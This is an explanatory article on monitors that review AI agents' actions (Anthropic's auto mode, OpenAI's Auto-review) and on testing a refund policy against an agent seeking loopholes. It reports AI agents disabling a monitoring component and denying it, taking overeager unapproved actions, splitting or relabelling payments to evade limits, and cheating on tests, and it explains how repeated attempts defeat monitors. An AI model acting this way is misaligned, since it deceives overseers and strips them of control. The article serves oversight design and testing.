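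Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. Actions the sandbox allows go ahead without review. To do anything else, Codex has to ask permission, and Auto-review sends the request to a separate reviewing agent instead of a person.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer gets a condensed record of the session along with the request. The record includes the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised the action clearly enough (OpenAI, 2026).

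*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Auto-review, which the company released in April 2026. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted somebody without Auto-review. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

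Reviewing this way takes few resources, but its effectiveness depends on where the boundary lies. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent could do harm inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it. A company would take the same risk if it reviewed only payments above $50, since the agent could split a large payment into small ones.

### What the monitor gains and loses by seeing less

The two systems differ most in how they treat the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls.

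| Evidence | Auto mode | Auto-review | Why show it | Why withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Shown | Shown | They establish what the user asked for. | The monitor may read too much into them. |
| Agent's tool calls | Shown, except lookups | Relevant ones shown | They are the conduct to be judged. | A long record is harder to read. |
| Agent's prose | Withheld | Visible updates shown, hidden reasoning withheld | It can explain an odd-looking action. | It can talk the monitor into a bad decision. |
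| Tool results | Withheld | Relevant ones shown | They show where a name or number came from. | They can contain instructions planted by an attacker. |

Anthropic tried other combinations first. When the classifier was also given the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions, which are well meant but unapproved. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's own framing. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

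An agent's account of its own actions can be unreliable. In October 2026 an agent at OpenAI removed a monitoring component while adapting some code and denied it when questioned, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026). A monitor could have detected the removal by comparing the code before and after, without relying on the agent's account. In a second incident that month, an agent told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, took this to cover automated security alerts and cleared their recipient list. OpenAI requires Auto-review for all internal use of Codex and has since revised it to block attempts to disable monitoring.

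Withholding tool results also keeps the classifier from checking some facts. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. The classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Similarly, if the agent runs a command that shows a code repository to be public, the classifier sees the command but not its output, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user may have to say in a message that the repository is public.

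Anthropic has partly solved this by having ordinary software supply the missing facts. Before a command that could destroy unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. When code is about to be sent somewhere, it also looks up whether the destination is public or private. The agent doesn't write or select this information, so the classifier can use it without trusting the agent.

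A refund monitor needs much more of this than a programming monitor does. It can't apply the policy without the price of the order, the customer's running total, any overcharge and any approval. In an ordinary agent's log, these would all be tool results. The company's software should fetch them from the original systems each time the agent proposes a payment, so that the monitor doesn't need the agent's note.

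The user's messages also carry less authority here. A programmer who asks Claude Code to delete a file usually has the right to delete it, but a customer who asks for $900 has no authority to approve the payment, and "your manager already agreed" is only a claim. The monitor should use the customer's messages to work out what the payment is for, as clause 4 requires, and accept consent only from the approvals system.

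### Auto mode's first results and stretched consent

Anthropic tested the first version on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked about 850 of the 10,000 calls. The second stage cut this to about 40, but it also let through roughly five overeager actions that the first stage had caught. That is probably a good trade for programmers, since a tool that wrongly stops one call in 12 is hard to work with. It looks worse for large refunds, because even slight suspicion justifies asking a manager about a $900 payment. The company could therefore treat the first stage's strict verdict as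 final above $500 and use the second stage only for smaller sums.

The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases. With about nine misses, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 9% to 30%. Still, a real agent attempted these actions, which makes them more informative than a larger set of invented ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier. The classifier accepted this apparent approval without checking whether it covered the specific action and the damage it could do. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix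 this but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

A monitor could easily make the same mistake with refunds, by treating a manager's "please sort this customer out", or last week's approval of $400 for the same person, as consent to pay $900. Anthropic's current documentation says that to give consent, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and that the approval covers one action unless the user says otherwise. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch that would be overwritten.

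Some rules, including the one against sending private data outside, apply even when the user consents. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. For these rules, the classifier doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, which is the judgment it makes least reliably.

The refund company has an easier problem than Anthropic, because software can compare the payment with an entry in the approvals system. Programmers give consent in ordinary sentences, so Anthropic needs a classifier to interpret them.

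### How well people do the same job

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how careful human reviewers are in practice, which helps in judging whether a 17% miss rate is poor. It hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

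The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Even if every command had needed the consent of both, the testers would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. They also got worse over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

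The comparison is probably biased toward auto mode. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a clearly dangerous command is easier for a classifier to judge than a user's ambiguous request. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But the decline over a session fits what Anthropic sees among real users, who now approve 97% of single permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so they read carefully when a decision looks worth the effort.

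This matters for the refund policy because it relies on a manager's approval. The purpose-only version would send every payment to a manager, who would soon approve them by habit. The full version's thresholds and exceptions limit these requests to a few, which also makes the manager more likely to read them.

### Why the published rates can't be ranked

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases. Its 9.7% miss rate is not directly comparable to auto mode's 17% because the two companies measured different things.

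| System | Result | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 17% missed | 52 real overeager actions |
| Auto mode | 11% missed | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, planted in a study |
| Auto mode | 5.7% missed | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside |
| Auto-review | 9.7% missed | Synthetic overeager cases |
| Auto mode | 0.4% wrongly blocked | 10,000 real tool calls |
| Auto-review | 0.9% denied | Real requests to leave the sandbox |

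Auto mode's miss rate varies threefold across sets of cases, and Auto-review's is in the middle of that range. The real overeager actions gave the highest of the four miss rates. Invented cases may be easier to catch because their writers know the danger and tend to make it visible.

The last two rows differ in their denominators. Auto-review considers only the small share of actions that leave the sandbox, which are presumably the more doubtful ones. It denied 0.9% of those, which looks worse than auto mode's 0.4%, but only 0.07% of all actions, which looks better. A denial is also not necessarily a false alarm, because OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that its staff had approved, and staff can approve a request they should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues list tired human reviewers among the reasons for building the system.

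Both products have also changed. Auto mode now runs on a newer model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review in the summer of 2026 and revised it in October. A company choosing a monitor for refunds would learn more by testing each candidate on a few hundred of its own past payments.

### What a refusal should tell the agent

After a refusal, the agent still has a customer waiting, and an explanation helps it find an acceptable way to continue. OpenAI's reviewer returns its reasons with each denial, and in more than half of cases Codex then found a solution that the reviewer accepted.

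A persistent agent can use the same explanation to work out what to change. An agent that reads "Blocked: $1,200 is above the $500 limit" can try smaller payments, and the agent in the television case made three. In most sessions, Anthropic's classifier now gives the agent only the name of the rule behind the block, such as "Data Exfiltration". This hides the details of the classifier's reasoning, but an agent that can't tell which part of its action caused the problem may give up on a legitimate task.

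A refund company gains little by keeping the $500 limit out of a refusal if the agent's own instructions already mention it. The refusal is more useful if it states the honest next step: "This payment needs a manager's approval. Request it, and tell the customer that the payment is waiting." An agent that follows this can finish the task without looking for another way to make the payment.

Some refusals are meant to make the agent try again in a different form. Auto mode blocks a command that deletes a whole folder if the command refers to the folder by a placeholder and the classifier can't tell what it stands for. If the agent repeats the command with the folder's full name, the classifier can judge it and may allow it. A refund monitor could similarly reject a payment with no order number and prompt the agent to supply one. Retrying this way gives the monitor more information about the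 same act, unlike paying the customer under another label, which gives it less.

Anthropic's refusals come with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. OpenAI tells its agent "Do not pursue the same outcome via workaround, indirect execution, or policy circumvention", and requires it to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude Code tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that and asked the user what to do.

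For refunds, "the same outcome" needs a definition. The customer with the laptop may well deserve $900, and an agent told never to pursue that outcome might refuse to help at all. The policy forbids paying a large sum without a manager's consent, so the instruction should read, "Do not give this customer the blocked amount in any other form unless a manager approves it." The agent may still ignore this, so the monitor needs a record of the payments it has just refused in order to apply clause 7 to whatever the agent tries next.

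### How many attempts the agent should get

Suppose the monitor misses 5% of the payments it should block, and each attempt is independent of the others, like a roll of a die. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets through | Which limit stops the agent here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | |
| 3 | 14% | Three refusals in a row, in both systems |
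| 10 | 40% | Auto-review: ten refusals in the last 50 reviews |
| 20 | 64% | Auto mode: 20 refusals in a session |

A monitor that looks reliable on single actions can therefore be unreliable against an agent that keeps trying. Both companies stop the agent after three refusals in a row. In Auto-review, any review that doesn't end in a refusal resets that count, so an agent that mixes harmless requests with forbidden ones could make many more attempts. The higher limits would still stop that agent, but by then the monitor is much more likely to have missed a forbidden request.

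Real attempts are not independent. If the agent sends the same $900 refund again, the monitor reads almost the same text and will almost always return the same verdict. A 5% miss rate may mean that the monitor always misses certain payments, 1 in 20, and always catches the rest. In that case, 20 identical attempts are no more likely to succeed than one, and the formula greatly overstates the risk.

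The formula understates the risk if the agent learns from each refusal. Suppose the first attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, the second 15% because the agent has changed the label, and the third 30% because it has also changed the amount. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.70, or about 43%, three times what the formula gives for three attempts. But earlier attempts can count against the agent if the monitor sees them. A $900 credit attracts more suspicion just after a refused $900 refund than it would alone.

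A limit on refusals does not stop an action that the policy's wording permits. Under the original refund rule, the agent succeeded on its second attempt by switching to a credit, so it would never have reached a limit of three refusals.

The response to reaching the limit matters as much as the number. When auto mode reaches it, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. That user may be the tired approver from the August study, although a request that appears after hours of silence should get more attention than the fiftieth in a row. Codex instead ends the current turn. A Codex user can also overrule a denial, but this allows only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry and may still refuse it.

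An agent that runs unattended has nobody to ask, so the first version of auto mode ended the run at the limit. By November 2026 Anthropic had changed this, and the agent now keeps working while the blocked action stays blocked. A single obstacle no longer wastes a night's work, but the agent can make unlimited attempts. OpenAI gives developers stricter advice for a separate monitor that reviews agents' conduct after the fact. After an alert, developers should stop all further actions in the affected conversation, avoid retrying the blocked work automatically, and have a person check what the agent has already changed. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the alert.

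A refund agent mostly works unattended, and customers can't approve its payments. When the monitor first refuses a payment for lack of approval, the company could pass the case to a manager and freeze further payments on that order, except the $50 credit, until the manager decides. The agent then gets one attempt at a large payment instead of three or 20, and it can keep helping other customers in the meantime. The company should count refusals by customer and order, because a per-session count resets when the customer opens a new chat. It should leave out refusals caused by a breakdown, such as the monitor returning no verdict. Those payments still have to wait, but the refusals aren't evidence that the agent was looking for a way around the policy.

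## Testing the policy before and after it goes into use

The refund company now has eight clauses, software that fetches the records, and a freeze on further payments after a refusal. Before the agent pays real customers, somebody should try to defeat the policy on paper. A monitor that applied the original rule correctly let the $900 credit through, so the test has to start from what the company wants to prevent:

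1. List the outcomes the policy should prevent, without using the policy's own terms.
2. Look for routes to each outcome that the wording permits, using people who know the business and a model.
3. Have the policy's author label each case by what the author intended, before seeing the monitor's verdict.
4. Reword each case without changing its effect, and compare the verdicts.
5. Patch the policy.
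6. Search again for other routes that use the same mechanism.
7. Score the patched policy on cases that the person who wrote the patch has never seen.
8. Check again for false alarms on ordinary payments.

### A gap in the overcharge exception

For the refund policy, the list of outcomes might start with a customer getting more than $500 for one order without a manager's consent. It should also include a customer getting back more than they paid. Clause 1 doesn't mention that outcome, probably because it seemed too obvious to write down, so the policy lets the agent refund $500 on a $40 mug.

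Someone in the accounts department then finds a loophole that could lose the shop more money. The shop has charged a customer's card twice for a $900 laptop. Clause 6 lets the agent repay an overcharge without approval, up to the amount shown in records the agent can't change. The repayment doesn't count towards the order's total or the customer's. Those records date from before the complaint, so they still show a $900 overcharge after the agent has repaid it. The agent can send another $900 the next day, leaving the customer with the laptop and a refund of both charges. Clause 7 might stop the second payment, but only if the monitor knows about the first, which neither total includes.

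The obvious patch is "The agent may repay an overcharge only once." The underlying problem is that the company pays twice for one mistake, and a search for other ways this can happen turns up a case the patch allows. The customer disputes the duplicate charge, the bank reverses it, and the agent then repays it for the first time. The patch also delays an honest customer who split the price of a $1,200 television evenly between two cards and was charged twice on each. The company has to return $600 to each card, which takes two payments.

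A better patch limits the exception to what the company still owes:

> The agent may repay an overcharge without approval, up to the amount the company still owes according to records the agent cannot change.

| Case | Author's label | Clause 6 as drafted | "Only once" | "Still owes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 overcharge, repaid for the first time | Allow | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| The same $900, repaid again | Ask a manager | Allows: a miss | Blocks | Blocks |
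| $900 repaid after the bank has reversed the charge | Ask a manager | Allows: a miss | Allows: a miss | Blocks |
| Second $600 of a $1,200 overcharge on two cards | Allow | Allows | Blocks: a false alarm | Allows |

The new wording works only if the company's software subtracts earlier repayments and bank reversals from the amount before passing it to the monitor. The search after the patch matters because a patch can block one route without removing the underlying mechanism, as happened repeatedly in SocioHack.

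### What AI searches for tax loopholes suggest

The accounts clerk found the double repayment because bank reversals are part of the job. A model has less information about the company but can check many more combinations of steps. The best evidence on how well models find loopholes this way comes from tax law.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University proposed Shelter Check, a system that would read proposed changes to tax law and find loopholes before the changes become law (*AI project targets hidden tax shelters*, Route Fifty, 2023). It was meant to find tax strategies before accountants and lawyers do (*OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?*, 2023). In *Posting Through the Singularity*, Shapiro (2026) applies a similar idea to law in general and compares it with the software Microsoft used to find bugs in Windows device drivers before release.

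Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, reconstructed 36 known US tax strategies, each of which took an expert at least nine hours. They gave two models from 2024 the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal of each strategy, and asked for a strategy that would work. An expert judged 18 of the 72 answers fully workable, and one of those appears to be new.

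In the new strategy, an investment fund makes two opposite bets, so that one loses exactly what the other gains. The fund closes the losing bet while the taxpayer is its largest investor. Other investors then invest, and the fund closes the winning bet later in the same tax year. If each bet moves by $100,000 and the taxpayer's share of the fund falls from 80% to 30% between the two closings, the taxpayer reports $80,000 of the loss but only $30,000 of the gain, although the fund broke even.

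Models were worse at recognising strategies that fail. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that the strategy clearly no longer worked, then asked models whether it was at least potentially viable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the broken strategies, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks, but a policy author should still expect a mix of useful suggestions and ones that don't work. Checking suggestions costs much less for refunds than for tax, where experts can charge more than $1,000 an hour, because the company can try a suggested route in a test copy of its payment system and see whether the money arrives.

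Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, searched more systematically. They translated a small set of laws into formal rules and had a program explore how a multinational company could set up subsidiaries in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland, with Bermuda as a tax haven. They then compared the after-tax profits of economically equivalent plans, with the same business in every country. Under well-designed laws, these profits should be nearly equal. Instead, they fell into distinct groups, and the plans in the most profitable group relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law. These provisions belong to the "Dutch sandwich", part of a scheme that companies used to avoid billions of dollars in tax. The researchers had chosen the laws with that scheme in mind, so the result shows that the method can recover a known loophole but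 not that it would find an unknown one.

The same comparison works for refunds. The policy's author picks an end state, such as a returned $900 laptop and a customer with $900 to spend, and lists the sequences of tool calls that lead to it. Suppose the agent gains a gift card tool, so it now has five tools: refunds, goodwill credits, price corrections, expenses and gift cards. There are 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 possible sequences of one to three calls, so software can try each with a few different amounts. The monitor should give the same verdict on every sequence that reaches the end state without approval.

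The monitor probably won't catch three $300 gift cards, because they aren't payments under clause 2 and the running total leaves them out. If the agent starts with gift cards, there is also no refused refund on record, so the gifts look unrelated to the monitor. The remedy is to have the software include gift cards in the totals.

### Testing the search and the test cases

If a model finds no gaps in a policy, either the policy is sound or the model missed them. Planting a known flaw helps show how well the model searches. For *Legal Zero-Days* (2025), expert lawyers spent three to ten hours per puzzle planting subtle flaws in real legislation to test whether models could find them. The refund policy's author can plant one in a minute by deleting "It covers one payment" from clause 5, then ask the model to search the altered policy. If the model doesn't notice that the agent can now use one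 approval twice, its failure to find gaps in the real policy is only weak evidence that the policy is sound.

The same deletion also tests the test cases. If no verdict changes, no case depends on the deleted words. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing formal rules on agents' tools, recommends it for policies. It also recommends covering every rule with tests and including scenarios from people who didn't write the policy.

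*Inverting the Shield* (2026) describes a program that translates a policy into formal logic and uses that to generate test requests across the policy's rules. This is a good way to avoid neglecting a clause, but tests derived only from the text will miss what the text leaves out. Clause 6 doesn't mention bank reversals, so a program working only from that clause is unlikely to generate a test for them.

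### Labelling cases by intent

The author labels the second $900 repayment "ask a manager" even though clause 6, as first drafted, permits it. If the author labeled cases by the policy's wording, every exploit would count as correct.

NIST, the US standards institute, takes the same approach to tests of AI agents, where models sometimes find the answer without solving the problem. Some agents asked to fix bugs in a public code project searched the project's history and found information added after the point where the task was set. NIST counts a solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if it breaks no explicit rule. Such a solution may stop the test from measuring the intended skill, whatever the model understood. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate but important issue. At the refund company, the author can label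 a case without considering what the agent understood, though that matters to whoever chooses the repair.

The author should write the labels before seeing the monitor's verdicts, because a well-argued "allow" can be persuasive. Having a second person label the cases independently also helps. If their labels differ on a case, the company should settle what the policy is meant to achieve there before blaming the monitor.

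### Rewording and random variation

Testers then reword each labelled case in several ways without changing the facts, as in the policy's paired examples, to check that the verdict doesn't depend on the wording.

A monitor's verdict can change between runs even when nothing has been reworded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* reports a 6.8% baseline rate of inconsistent verdicts for GPT-5.4-mini, at the setting meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible. In a set of 100 reworded cases, about seven changes could therefore be chance. The policy's author should first run each case several times unchanged to measure this baseline, then count only the changes beyond it.

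In the same study, moving a policy's exceptions to the front without altering their content changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the baseline, depending on the model. Anyone who tidies up the refund policy should therefore repeat the test, even if no rule has changed.

### Test customers who have read the policy

An agent can also look safe in a test because the testers aren't trying hard enough. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, using the airline and shop simulations from τ-bench. τ-bench scores whether the agent takes the right actions, which is a poor way to test a prohibition. An agent that tries to make a forbidden cancellation but enters the wrong booking number fails the task, even though the airline has lost nothing. The researchers therefore relabelled the cases by the action that should not happen.

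To find such actions for the airline, the researchers ran an agent without any policy, compared its actions with the correct ones, and inspected the differences by hand. Of the 50 airline tasks, 20 contained a request that the policy forbids. A refund company could do the same in a simulation by removing the agent's refund rules and checking which extra payments it makes.

The researchers then had a model play the customer. In some runs it made the forbidden request directly, and in others it worked from a plan that other models had prepared after reading the airline's policy. The table shows how often a GPT-4o agent took the forbidden action.

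| | Plain test customer | Test customer with a plan based on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| In a single attempt | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| At least once in four attempts | 60.0% | 85.0% |

Generic pressure, such as emotional appeals or repeated demands, succeeded in at most 50% of single attempts. Removing the component that picked out the relevant parts of the policy lowered the planned approach's success rate from 70% to 55%, so a good part of its success came from knowing the policy.

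For the shop, the researchers added a simple rule that the agent must authenticate a customer before doing anything sensitive. The GPT-4o agent broke the rule in 2.5% of the policy-aware customer's attempts, while a Qwen2.5 70B agent broke it in 31.7%. A clear rule helps, but some models still need software to enforce it.

Nakash and colleagues also tried three defences. Telling the agent that the policy outranks the customer did little. Repeating the policy before every reply helped, especially when the reminder contained only the relevant parts. Even against the best defence, the policy-aware customer still succeeded in more than 80% of cases on average after four attempts.

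The study used only 20 airline cases and models that are now old, and it had no separate monitor. Its customers were the ones trying to get round the policy, whereas the refund company is mainly worried about its agent. The study's rates therefore don't apply to the refund company, but the difference between the two kinds of customer shows why at least some of the company's testers should have the full policy and a reason to look for ways round it.

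### Apollo Research's test of auto mode

Apollo Research and Anthropic have tried the second half of the procedure, from the patch to the unseen cases, under realistic conditions. In 2026 Apollo, a UK AI safety startup, spent two weeks testing Anthropic's auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier. Apollo then retested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

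The improved classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

The 2% matters more than it looks because it applies to a much larger group. Suppose there were 1,000 held-out attacks and the classifier originally missed 120. Catching half of those removes 60 misses. Newly missing 2% of the 880 it used to catch adds about 18, for a new total of 78, or 7.8%. The new misses cancel nearly a third of the gain, and a company that retested only the attacks it had set out to fix wouldn't see them.

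Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The trial is therefore good evidence that testing on unseen cases is useful, but weaker evidence that rewriting a policy's text would help as much. Anthropic doesn't report whether false alarms increased in the retest. It also warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted.

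A company should keep both the test cases it has fixed and the unseen ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning successful attacks into repeatable tests, so that people notice if a later change reopens an old gap. But once the person writing patches has seen a case, it no longer shows how the policy handles new ones. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of their 36 tax strategies, partly to keep the rest out of future models' training data.

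The refund company should divide its cases by mechanism. A television overcharge repaid twice is hardly new to someone who has already seen a laptop overcharge repaid twice. Bank reversals would be a better choice for the held-out set, as long as nobody mentions them to the person writing the patch.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the monitor makes no mistakes on 100 cases that it should block. Its true miss rate could still be about 3%. If the miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

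(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3 / n.

| Independent cases without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single miss in 100 cases raises the limit to nearly 5%.

The cases are often not fully independent. If the company describes each of ten exploits in ten ways, it has 100 cases but only ten mechanisms. If the monitor always catches or misses all ten versions of an exploit together, the test is only as informative as ten independent cases, and the true miss rate could be as high as 26%. Similarly, Nakash and colleagues ran each of their 20 airline cases four times, which gave 80 results but covered only 20 situations.

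The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test, so a larger sample doesn't help if all its cases are easy to catch. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested one monitor at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*. According to 葉 (2026), in *AI安全監控評測現盲點 漏報率落差達百倍恐釀防禦假象*, the monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the researchers generated the test cases.

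False alarms are much easier to measure because the company already has plenty of honest payments, about 4,500 a month at 150 a day. It can replay a month's payments under the old and new versions of the policy and have someone read only those with different verdicts. Suppose the patched overcharge exception wrongly blocks nine more payments a month. At $15 each, that costs $135 a month, so the patch is worthwhile if it prevents one $900 double repayment every six months.

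### Checking where the money went

Once the policy is in use, its gaps don't show up in the monitor's log, because a payment that falls into a gap is recorded as correctly allowed. So the company has to audit outcomes as well as verdicts, using bank and stock records that neither the agent nor the monitor produces.

Most refund problems show up in two figures. One is the customer's net gain, which is the money they got back plus the price of the goods they kept, minus what they paid. The other is how much the company sent them without approval, excluding refunds for genuine overcharges.

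| Case | Customer paid | Money back | Goods kept | Net gain | Sent without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop charged twice, repaid once | $1,800 | $900 | $900 | $0 | $0 |
| Laptop charged twice, repaid twice | $1,800 | $1,800 | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Returned laptop, $900 goodwill credit | $900 | $900 | $0 | $0 | $900 |
| Broken $40 mug, $500 refund | $40 | $500 | $0 | $460 | $500 |
| Late $60 parcel, $30 goodwill credit | $60 | $30 | $60 | $30 | $30 |

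An auditor could look into every net gain above $50 and every unapproved sum above $500. The $900 credit shows up only in the last column, because the customer deserved the money but nobody approved it. The mug refund is within the $500 limit, so the auditor would catch it only by its net gain.

Anthropic audited real programming sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. The grades don't depend on who allowed the action, so the audit can expose wrong approvals by either a person or auto mode. But it covered only flagged sessions, so it can't count harm that the safety systems missed.

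To find such cases, somebody has to read a sample of the payments the monitor allowed. Suppose five in every 1,000 are exploits. A random sample of 20 payments has less than a 10% chance of including one, and ten weekly samples have a 63% chance. The company will find more by also reading the largest payments and the accounts of customers just below the monthly limit. It should still keep the random sample, because the targeted one covers only the places where the author already expects trouble.

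A model can help read the payments, but the company should check the model against exploits that people have found. AISI did this with an automated monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations. The monitor could still miss some instances, so AISI presents its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

When somebody finds a bad payment, the log should contain the agent's request, the records the monitor received, its verdict, and the versions of the policy and the model. The company needs the records the monitor received to tell whether a clause was wrong or the software failed to report a bank reversal, and to add the incident to its tests and replay it after each change.

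Appeals are another source of cases, but they are one-sided, because a customer whose refund the monitor wrongly blocked will complain and one who received $900 too much probably won't. A company that learns only from appeals will therefore keep adding exceptions, like those that led to the $900 credit and the double repayment. Each exception added after an appeal should go through the same search for permitted routes as the original policy.

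### Patch the text, change the permissions or retrain the agent

The right repair depends on what went wrong.

| What the company finds | Repair |
|---|---|
| The wording permits something its author wanted to prevent, such as repaying an overcharge twice. | Patch the text. |
| The wording forbids the payment, but the monitor allowed it. | Correct the monitor's records or instructions, or change the model. |
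| The agent can do something that no honest task requires, such as refunding more than the customer paid. | Remove the permission. |
| The agent keeps looking for ways round many different rules. | Change its instructions or targets, then retrain or replace it if that fails. |

Removing a permission is usually the most reliable repair if the company can do without the action. If the refund tool rejects any amount above what the customer paid for the order, the $500 mug refund becomes impossible, and the monitor doesn't have to recognise it. AISI also tightened agents' internet access after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

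Patching the policy's text is quick and suits actions that the agent sometimes needs to take, such as repaying an overcharge. Cao argues that loopholes belong to the policy, not to a particular agent, so replacing the agent doesn't close them. Even if a better-behaved agent leaves a loophole alone, the company's next agent may exploit it.

Retraining takes the most work and can make matters worse. If the company rewards the agent for settling complaints with payments that the monitor allows, it recreates the conditions under which the model in SocioHack learned to exploit loopholes. Liu and colleagues call for outcome audits and expert review before feedback from real use goes into training. For the refund agent, that means rewarding a settled complaint only after the audit confirms where the money went. The retrained agent may look for other ways around the policy, so the company has to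 repeat the search and the tests before it lets the agent pay customers again.
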